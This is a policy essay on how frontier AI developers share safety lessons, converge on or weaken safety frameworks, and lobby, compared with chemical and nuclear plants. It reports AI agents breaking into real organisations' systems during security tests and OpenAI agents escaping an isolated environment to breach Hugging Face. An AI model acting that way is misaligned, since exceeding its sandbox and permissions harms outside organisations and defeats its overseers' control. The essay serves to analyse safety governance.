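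The exercise tested models that were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. Each company was also better at getting good results from its own models than from the other's. The companies remained rivals. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

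Several proposals from 2026 would make such work more regular. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested in September that competing developers test one another's models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body is meant to support outside tests before release, set norms for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to the financial journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It is undecided who would have to join, and the planners don't expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations.

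OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document from September 2026. Unlike the Forum's members, the signatories include all five probable large developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". But that promise falls far short of a procedure for sharing information about failures.

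In Europe, companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice acknowledge that sharing test methods and equipment has advantages, and that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risks. Both acknowledgements are in the recitals, the introductory text that guides the chapter's interpretation (Future of Life Institute edition). The chapter's main commitments have more practical force, because a company that promises to keep its framework at the state of the art has to follow what its rivals are doing.

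### Trade secrets

The Forum's paper says a company may hold back information because it fears a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit, or the loss of an advantage over competitors. It adds that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem creates a duty to report it to the state. The Forum therefore wants companies to report near misses mostly through voluntary channels, and wants mandatory reporting to stay narrow. The argument has some merit, although the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the mandatory reports.

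A chemical plant can often share its safety practices without revealing its trade secrets. A paint maker, for example, can explain how it inspects its tanks without giving away its formula. AI developers find this harder because the same method can improve both safety and the product. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces the risk that it will act against its developer's wishes, but also makes it more useful to customers. If a developer fully explained why its training method works, rivals could use the explanation to improve their own models.

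The redaction rules in the state laws leave much of this choice to developers, and New York's act does not require a developer to show a rival what it removed.

Legal protection could persuade companies to share more. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health-statistics website prompted a review for the Australian government. In November 2026 the review recommended exploring protections for organisations that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government accepted the review's recommendations. But the new AI law it announced the same day doesn't yet address limits on how officials may use what a company reports about an incident. The Chemical Safety Board has had a version of this protection for decades.

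### What competition law allows

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making private agreements, and it is more likely to matter when there are few rivals. No customer will notice if two of several hundred metalworking shops compare degreasers, but if four companies that sell most of the world's advanced AI agree on anything, customers may not be able to buy elsewhere.

American officials distinguish between sharing information about a danger and agreeing on what to sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that companies could exchange technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm article published on Mondaq, applies the same reasoning to AI. Exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defences resemble the cyber case, while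 discussions about release dates, training spending or the pace of development are much closer to an agreement to restrict output.

A conversation about safety can easily reveal commercial plans too. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw may want to tell a rival, "We are delaying our release until we fix this, and you should check your model too." That sentence gives the rival a safety warning but also reveals the developer's release plan.

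Officials have mostly rejected calls for an exemption from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver in September 2026 so that developers could discuss safety and pace their work. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was enough but offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

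The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, convened a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption and would welcome guidance from the agencies. One saw a problem in relying on safety as a defence. In a 1978 case about a professional society of engineers, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. If a company restricts competition for the sake of safety, a court may therefore refuse to weigh the safety benefit against the harm to competition.

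Guidance would help less than it appears to, because it binds only the agencies that issue it. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the Center for AI Safety reports that one already has, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing statutory protections, including one for joint research ventures, are only partial.

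These antitrust limits apply mainly to agreements about the pace of development, and leave developers free to exchange jailbreaks, test methods and accounts of past failures. Developers may still share much less than the law allows, because when the boundary is uncertain, a cautious company lawyer will advise against even a legally defensible conversation. A business-review letter, in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement, would remove much of the excuse for that caution.

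### Anonymous reports from a group of ten

California and New York will each collect incident reports from every developer and publish a yearly summary, which could in principle do for AI what the EPA's pooled accident histories do for chemicals. But both states allow these summaries to include only anonymised and aggregated information.

Suppose two of ten developers report incidents in a year. The state announces that it reviewed five reports, three about internal use of a model and two about use by customers. The first developer filed two of the internal reports and one of the customer reports, so it can subtract these from the totals and learn that the other developer filed one of each. It can do this only if it knows that just one other company reported, but with ten companies, shared contractors and a busy trade press, it may well know or guess.

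If the state left out the categories and published only the total, the first developer could still work out that the other had two incidents, but not which categories they fell into. Announcing only "fewer than ten incidents" would protect both companies better, but developers would learn little from it.

Technical details can also reveal which company an incident came from. Suppose each yes-or-no fact about an incident rules out half of the companies it could have come from. After *k* facts, *N* companies shrink to *N*/2^*k*. With ten companies, four facts are enough to leave only one, because 2^4 is 16. With 12,000 plants, it takes 14. A useful account of an AI incident would probably have to include four such facts: whether the model was in internal use, whether it was acting as an agent, whether a contractor was involved, and whether the developer's own monitoring caught the problem.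 Real facts don't divide companies so neatly, but a single unusual one, such as a release date, can identify a developer.

Competition authorities have faced the same problem with small numbers of firms. Until 2023, American agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data among competitors if at least five of them contributed, none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure, and a third party combined the data so that nobody could identify the source. A report on two AI developers would fail the first two conditions.

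The chemical rules give firms much less anonymity than the AI laws do, although a plant would be far harder to identify among thousands than an AI developer among a few. A plant's accident history is part of its own plan, and the Chemical Safety Board names the companies it investigates. Readers can therefore ask the plant for more detail or compare the accident with the equipment on the site. Anonymity for AI developers also loses more information than anonymity for plants would.

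New York's office can share more than totals, because the act also directs it to include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could describe a flaw and its remedy without mentioning that an incident had revealed it, provided that the description doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. It could also ask a developer to agree to a named case study. The developer would lose little by agreeing if the incident had already been in the news. But the act doesn't provide a private channel for the most sensitive lessons, since the office's power to share incident reports covers other government bodies but not other developers.

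The reports also come out only once a year, so a developer could read about an incident a year after it happened, when the model involved may no longer be in use. The Forum's members can warn one another the same day.

### How nuclear plants learned

American nuclear power was also a small industry with a dangerous technology, and its companies learned from one another far more thoroughly than AI developers do. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It had about fifty member utilities in its early years. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

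The title refers to the utility executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to improve a badly run one.

INPO sent a team to each plant every year or two. The team included engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, who spent about two weeks watching control-room shifts, inspecting equipment and questioning staff. They graded the plant and discussed its faults with its managers. INPO kept the reports from the public, but at a yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, it announced which plants had done best and worst. The industry's mutual insurer also took the evaluations into account. The visiting engineers took what they learned back to their own utilities.

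The utilities also reported equipment failures and operating mistakes to INPO, whose analysts picked out the important ones and told every plant how to prevent similar ones. At the next visit, the team checked whether the plant had followed the advice.

Plants became more reliable over this period. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the same accident. Because every utility belonged to INPO, there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from peer review.

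Peer review also failed sometimes. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Commission shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's pressure on the owner's board helped change the leadership only after the shutdown. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither visiting peers nor federal inspectors had noticed the damage.

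### What AI developers lack

The most important difference is competition. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so a utility in Ohio could share what it knew with one in Georgia without losing customers.

Suppose there are ten AI developers, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost each of the others $5 billion in lost business and stricter rules. One developer has a safeguard that would lower the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points at each rival that adopted it. Sharing it with all nine would save that developer 9 × 0.001 × $5 billion, or $45 million, in expected losses. That is less than one day's sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year. If the safeguard would also help rivals win even a few customers, a developer that thinks only of profit will keep it to itself. A nuclear utility facing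 the same choice did not risk losing business by sharing.

Competition need not end such cooperation once it exists. From the late 1990s, many American nuclear plants began selling power in competitive markets, and INPO continued its reviews. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no sign that safety got worse at the plants that made this change. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, and one reactor rarely affects the market price, so a plant that helps another run safely doesn't lose its buyers. AI developers, by contrast, compete on their models' abilities, which are closely linked to the safeguards.

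Frontier AI developers also lack a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. New York's office can't shut down a developer that ignores its peers. The European AI Office comes closest, since it can restrict or withdraw a model.

Technology is a smaller obstacle to shared learning than it first appears. American reactors were of two main types and changed slowly, so advice about a pump stayed useful for decades. Frontier models change much faster, but leading developers face many of the same attacks, and a warning only needs to stay useful until the next generation of models. At that pace, a visit every two years would be far too slow.

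AI developers seem to share a fate to some extent. After the incidents of summer 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the whole industry to suspend development, including companies whose models were not at fault. Unlike the utilities, though, AI developers may also gain business from a rival's accident, because a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another the same afternoon.

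The closest equivalent to INPO's visits would be the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. If one organisation worked inside several developers, its staff would see which practices worked best. Developers would have to let them share some of what they saw, which a company that fears for its trade secrets will not want. The nuclear industry solved this problem by owning the organisation that did the reviews.

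### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026 one fault affected at least four developers. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, was giving models exercises that involved breaking into fictional companies. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems, often after mistaking them for part of the exercise.

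| Developer | How it learned of the breaches | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of 141,006 test runs, conducted with Irregular | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular informed it in late July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular informed it | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular informed it in late July | 18 September |

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) gives the order of the first three disclosures. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google and reports that Irregular confirmed all four cases were the same issue.

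Nobody knew about the breaches for the first few months. Anthropic's earliest dates from April, and Google's three date from May. If somebody had noticed the April breach and warned Irregular's other customers, the connection might have been closed before Google's tests. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered could not have raised the alarm, because they had not detected the intrusion, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

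In July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hamit describes this attack as separate from Irregular's cases because the agents had escaped from an isolated environment through an unknown flaw, whereas Irregular's tests had an open connection. Some reports nevertheless count it among those cases. Anthropic responded to the announcement by searching its own past tests for any sign that a model had reached the internet, and found its three cases. Published accident reports make the same kind of peer learning possible, because a company can check for failures like the ones a competitor has disclosed.

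Irregular's warnings then reached developers within days or weeks. The contractor could see more of the problem than any single developer could, much as INPO can see more than any of its member utilities. It also announced a technical paper on how to contain advanced models during such tests. A small industry can learn quickly through a shared supplier, but relying on one also concentrates the industry's risks. No single testing contractor serves most of America's chemical plants, so one contractor's mistake would affect only a small share of them.

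Google knew of the incident about seven weeks before the public did. It arranged for the three affected companies to be told, but saw no need to announce it publicly because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Google's silence probably did other developers little harm, since three companies had already described the same error. If Google had been Irregular's only affected customer, a developer using a different contractor might never have learned that it should check its own tests.

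The state laws played no visible part. Because the breaches injured nobody, California's yearly report will probably leave them out. Even if the state included them, it might write only that four developers had reported unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. The useful warning for another developer was the contractor's name and the nature of the error, but anybody who knew Irregular's customer list could have used that name to work out which companies had reported.

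## Do a few firms settle on common practices, and are these stricter or laxer?

In August 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The 2025 edition covers twelve companies. Most of their policies follow the same outline. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will add when a model crosses one.

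The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell tried to explain this kind of similarity in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient, and they described three routes:

- **Coercion:** a government, or another organisation they depend on, presses them all to do the same thing.
- **Imitation:** managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that looks successful.
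- **Shared professions:** people with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to every employer.

DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that organisations would converge faster if they had few organisational models to copy and their technology was uncertain. They left these hypotheses for others to test, but frontier AI fits both conditions.

### Three routes to the same framework

Coercion is the most visible way that firms come to share practices. California and New York require frameworks on the same ten subjects, and the EU's Code of Practice goes further. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Among the policies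 in METR's 2025 edition, only Google DeepMind's lists all four.

Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI come under both Californian and European rules. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, because training costs so much. If so, a European requirement about how to test a model will affect the version that Americans use. But Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and a company that doesn't sign may comply with the AI Act in its own way. The rules have also become more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four elements common to the laws and voluntary commitments it compares, including risk assessment, risk mitigation and publication of the company's safety protocol.

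Developers began by imitating one another. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. After that, imitation is hard to separate from political pressure, because sixteen companies promised governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that they would publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu among those that had not, despite their promise and the dozen policies they could have copied.

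The third route to common practices is through people. Massachusetts's authorised planners train at one institute. AI safety has no licence or standard training, but its small circle of specialists move between companies and use the same outside groups. METR proposed the idea of these policies in 2023 and has catalogued them since. Kodama and Chen wrote their guide to the law for staff at AI companies, and METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. One group of this size could hardly have as much influence over 12,000 chemical plants.

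### Where the frameworks agree and differ

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. The last column below counts only the five companies that are probably large frontier developers under the state laws: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

| Element | Of twelve companies | Of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | 5 |
| Accountability | 12 | 5 |
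| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 5 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 5 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 4 |

The five policies share six elements, and xAI's is the exception on each of the other three. All five cover the two main concerns, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Google DeepMind and xAI list loss of control or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

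METR's table records whether an element is present, which gives little indication of how demanding it is. For example, OpenAI and Meta both set thresholds for help with biological weapons, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's highest threshold, in the version METR examined, is met if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. If a rival releases a model that can help with the plan, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables it, while OpenAI's baseline would not change. xAI used a test score instead, and would release a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

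*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to measure how demanding their policies were. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The five probable large developers differed widely on governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, while xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored between 12% and 16%.

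The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has publicly promised. But the state laws enforce the document, so a weak one matters even if the company behaves well. On this evidence, the leading developers have converged on an outline and a short list of dangers, but much less on how much risk is acceptable or who can stop a release.

### A consensus of ten

Both state laws require a large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act defines sixteen terms, but "industry consensus best practices" is not one of them. The developer must do what its framework describes, but it does not have to adopt any particular practice.

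The phrase combines two ideas that can conflict. A best practice is what the most careful company does, whereas a consensus is what most or all companies accept. If consensus requires all five companies that are probably large developers, six of METR's nine elements qualify, and the other three fail only because of xAI. If it requires only a majority, all nine qualify. One reluctant company couldn't make that difference among 12,000 plants.

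The gap is larger when measured by strength. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A developer could claim to follow industry practice by matching either the typical framework or the best parts of every framework.

With so few companies, the developers create the consensus by which the state judges them. If three of five stop running an expensive test, it is no longer majority practice, and the other two can drop it without falling behind the consensus. Common practice can also benefit the public. The New York State Senate noted in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, and it then made publication compulsory. Such a law forces slower companies to catch up, but it can't raise the standard above what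 the leaders have already chosen.

OSHA's process-safety standard contains an older version of the clause, requiring a plant to document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". For a chlorine tank, these include the pressure-vessel code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first issued in 1914, and guidance from the Chlorine Institute, a trade body. The engineering society's committees include manufacturers, users, insurers and inspectors. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits such bodies, has traditionally counted a safety committee as balanced only if no interest group holds more than a third of the seats. The owner of one tank therefore has almost no influence over the code, and an inspector can look up in it how thick the tank's wall should be.

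An industry with many companies can still have lax standards. The US Chemical Safety Board criticised the oil industry's guidance on the corrosion that caused the 2012 Chevron fire for recommending thorough pipe inspections without requiring them. But the guidance was in writing, so investigators could compare it with what Chevron had done.

Nothing as detailed exists for frontier AI. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could fill the gap, but the three companies would then be helping to write the standards they are judged by. Limiting developers to one-third of the seats would help. On a committee of fifteen, they would have five seats, and the other ten would have to go to people who understand frontier models well enough to disagree with them.

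The EU's Code avoids part of the problem by having companies that sign it promise to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. When one company finds a better technique, the others have to match it, whereas a duty based on consensus would hold them only to typical practice.

### What pushes standards up

When there are only a few companies to rank, it is easy to see which comes last. Stelling and colleagues suggest that public comparison can also rebut a company's claim that a commitment is impractical, by showing that a rival has already made it. Their scores show how much companies could copy from each other. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, and a board committee can review management's decisions, which the board can reverse. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. The Emirati company G42 promises a yearly external audit of its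 compliance. Each of these scored 90%, and none requires a scientific breakthrough. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the leading five, although companies with less capable models also risk less by promising a lot.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also says that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The timing suggests that the law prompted the fuller frameworks at least as much as the index's rankings did.

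Companies in a group this small can also imitate each other very quickly. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI quickly pledged to match it. The group probably has five companies, so a third pledge would make a majority. But if a company doesn't write its pledge into its framework and the evaluators never arrive, a state can't sue it for failing to comply with that framework. The state would have to argue that the pledge was a misleading statement, which is harder if the company meant it at the time.

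### Which way the frameworks moved

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next, using twelve pairs of versions from seven companies. It counted only material changes, such as those to a threshold, the person responsible or the strength of the obligation. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially sped up research compared with the 2020–2024 rate ("e.g. 2x"). The next version referred only to "historical rates".

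The companies also made 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, 249 changes made the frameworks stricter and 230 made them laxer. Meta's latest revision added 57 of the new commitments. Without Meta, about 180 changes made the frameworks stricter and 219 made them laxer. These counts give a dropped pledge to stop training the same weight as a new pledge to hold an annual meeting, so they don't show whether the frameworks became safer overall.

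The revisions that companies published in 2026 moved in different directions:

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu has no 2026 revision for OpenAI. Its previous one, in 2025, weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten.

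Anthropic scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison and then loosened the most commitments, while Meta scored poorly on governance and then added the most. This is consistent with firms converging on the middle, but five companies are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has yet measured whether the frameworks became more alike.

It is also too early to tell whether SB 53 has made companies' commitments weaker or stronger. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, but the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them did not rise after it took effect. The share was 78% in versions published before then and 72% in later ones.

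SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but Zhu finds that the justification often leaves out what changed. When companies published some account of a revision, about 64% of the changes were either missing from it or identified only by general area. The share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. He suggests that the law should require companies to list every changed commitment and say whether it was strengthened or weakened. A state office with ten frameworks could check such a list in a few weeks.

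These results call for some caution because Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. He also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings only from 75% to 70%, so the overall direction is fairly secure even if the exact share is uncertain.

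### Anthropic's pause

The best-known change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. In the earlier version, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model in development was reaching abilities that required stronger security than the company had. It made this promise without waiting for rivals to do the same, although a separate clause let it lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Version 3.0 removed the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

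The case for the change is that one company's pause may achieve little. If the most careful of five developers stops and the other four carry on, the dangerous models arrive almost as soon, and the people building them are on average less careful. The careful company also loses revenue, staff and influence on policy. Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with other companies' unexplained retreats.

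The argument against the change also rests on the small number of firms. When there are only five, rivals can match one firm's promise to stop and critics can press them to do so, whereas the same promise would go unnoticed among thousands. A pause by one of the leaders also noticeably reduces the pressure on the rest. A promise to stop only when well ahead applies least when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0.

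Anthropic kept some of the promises it removed from its main policy. Zhu found that the company had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance framework, whose section on revisions closely follows SB 53's wording. Those commitments may therefore still be enforceable, although a reader who compared only the two versions of the main policy would think Anthropic had dropped them.

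### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's framework had a similar clause for cases where "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the previous version, allowed the company to consider how much risk a release would add to the risk competitors had already created.

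The reasoning holds for each company separately but not for several together. Suppose five companies have models that could help somebody make a weapon, and two of them remove their safeguards. Each of the two can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would change nothing, because an attacker would use the other's model. But together they have created all the danger, and removing it would require both to restore their safeguards.

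This argument also applies only to some dangers. A rival's carelessness may make a company's filter against weapons questions less useful, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the company's own model escapes control. The argument therefore doesn't justify a clause that covers every kind of risk. Chemical plants mostly create risks of the second kind. A leak at one plant doesn't make it safer to neglect a tank at another, and neither OSHA's standard nor the Risk Management Program lets a plant relax its precautions because a competitor has.

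The number of rivals affects how soon such a clause comes into use. If each of *n* rivals has a probability *p* of triggering it in a given year, and they act independently, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If, for illustration, the chance for each rival is 10% a year, the yearly chance for at least one is 41% with five rivals, 65% with ten and 79% with fifteen. Having fewer rivals delays this, but not by much, since five rivals over three years give the same 79% as fifteen over one.

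Rivals don't act independently. They face the same investors and customers, so they may all keep their safeguards in a calm year and all lower them in a bad one. If they always moved together, the yearly chance that at least one lowers its safeguards would stay at 10% however many there were. But once one developer lowers its safeguards, its model becomes the unprotected system that triggers a second developer's clause, and the second may trigger a third. One careless company could therefore lead all the others to lower safeguards they would have preferred to keep.

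The state laws do little to slow it. A developer must comply with its framework, but using an exception in the framework counts as complying. The developer apparently doesn't have to publish a justification either, because it hasn't modified the framework. New York's office could reduce the danger by asking companies to notify it before they use such an exception, with evidence of what the rival did. The office could then also contact the rival.

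### When everyone misses the same thing

Even a strict common practice has a drawback, because companies that use the same methods tend to miss the same dangers. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most companies test for dangers they have already listed, and their lists are similar. In its first framework, OpenAI had a team for identifying new kinds of risk and stated that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues cite that framework to show that this gap had not always existed. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

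Suppose five developers are each about to release a model with the same hidden flaw, and any one testing method has a 20% chance of missing it. If they all use the same method, they all get the same result, so there is a 20% chance that all five miss the flaw. With five independent methods, that chance falls to 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

However, variety makes it more likely that at least one developer misses the flaw. If five developers use independent methods, each with an 80% chance of finding it, that chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, compared with 20% if they share a method. If a single flawed release could cause a disaster and developers don't warn each other, they are safer using the same good test. Variety is better only if a company that finds the flaw warns the others before they release, so how much sameness is safe depends on how well companies share warnings.

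Safety practices at chemical plants vary somewhat because a waterworks and a refinery have different equipment and fail in different ways. AI developers have to create that variety deliberately. One way is to agree on a minimum set of tests and have each company add a second set, designed by people who have not seen the first. Outsiders can help. A METR employee spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But if every developer hired the same outsider, the whole industry would share that person's blind spots.

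## Do a few large firms shape the law more easily than thousands of plants?

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large firms might shape the law more easily. Suppose a change to the chemical-safety rules would save each of 12,000 plants $20,000 a year, or $240 million a year in total, and a campaign for it would cost $2 million. No plant would pay $2 million to save $20,000 a year, and each would benefit from the lighter rule whether or not it had contributed. If every manager waits for the others to pay, nobody campaigns. If ten AI developers shared the same $240 million, each would save $24 million a year, and any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign.

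George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated because politicians give them benefits, such as subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors, in return for votes and money. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete much.

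Large groups do organise, though. Olson explained that an association can attract members by selling them something else, such as cheap insurance, and spend part of the dues on lobbying. A few big members may also pay for most of the work and let the small ones benefit. Small groups can also disagree. If one of five developers tells a legislator that a rule is practical, the other four will find it harder to call it impossible. Research on companies in general doesn't settle the question. A 2014 review of lobbying research by John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter found that larger companies lobby more, but that results were mixed on whether concentrated industries do.

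Letters, committee papers and hearings show who asked for what in the AI laws. A change that suits a company is weak evidence that the company caused it, so the requests matter as much as the changes.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have created a state board for frontier models, required developers to be able to shut a model down, banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits. Developers could have been fined up to 10% of what they spent on computing power to train the model for a first offence that caused harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned an expert working group, and Wiener based SB 53 on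 its report.

In July 2025 a committee of the State Assembly made the new bill tougher despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The main addition was a yearly independent audit of whether each developer had followed its own safety plan. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It also limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million, to spare start-ups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

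Most of these additions lasted less than two months. In a second analysis, from September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares five of these changes with what opponents and companies had asked for.

| Change to SB 53 | Who had asked for something similar | Reason they gave |
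|---|---|---|
| Audits from 2030 removed | Business Software Alliance, a trade group | Too few qualified auditors, no common standards, and a risk to trade secrets |
| Attorney general loses the power to redefine "large developer"; the Department of Technology advises the legislature instead | California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups | Legislators should decide whom a law covers, and the attorney general lacks the expertise |
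| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Nobody by that figure; OpenAI had asked the governor to exempt smaller developers | Small companies are less able to bear the cost of compliance |
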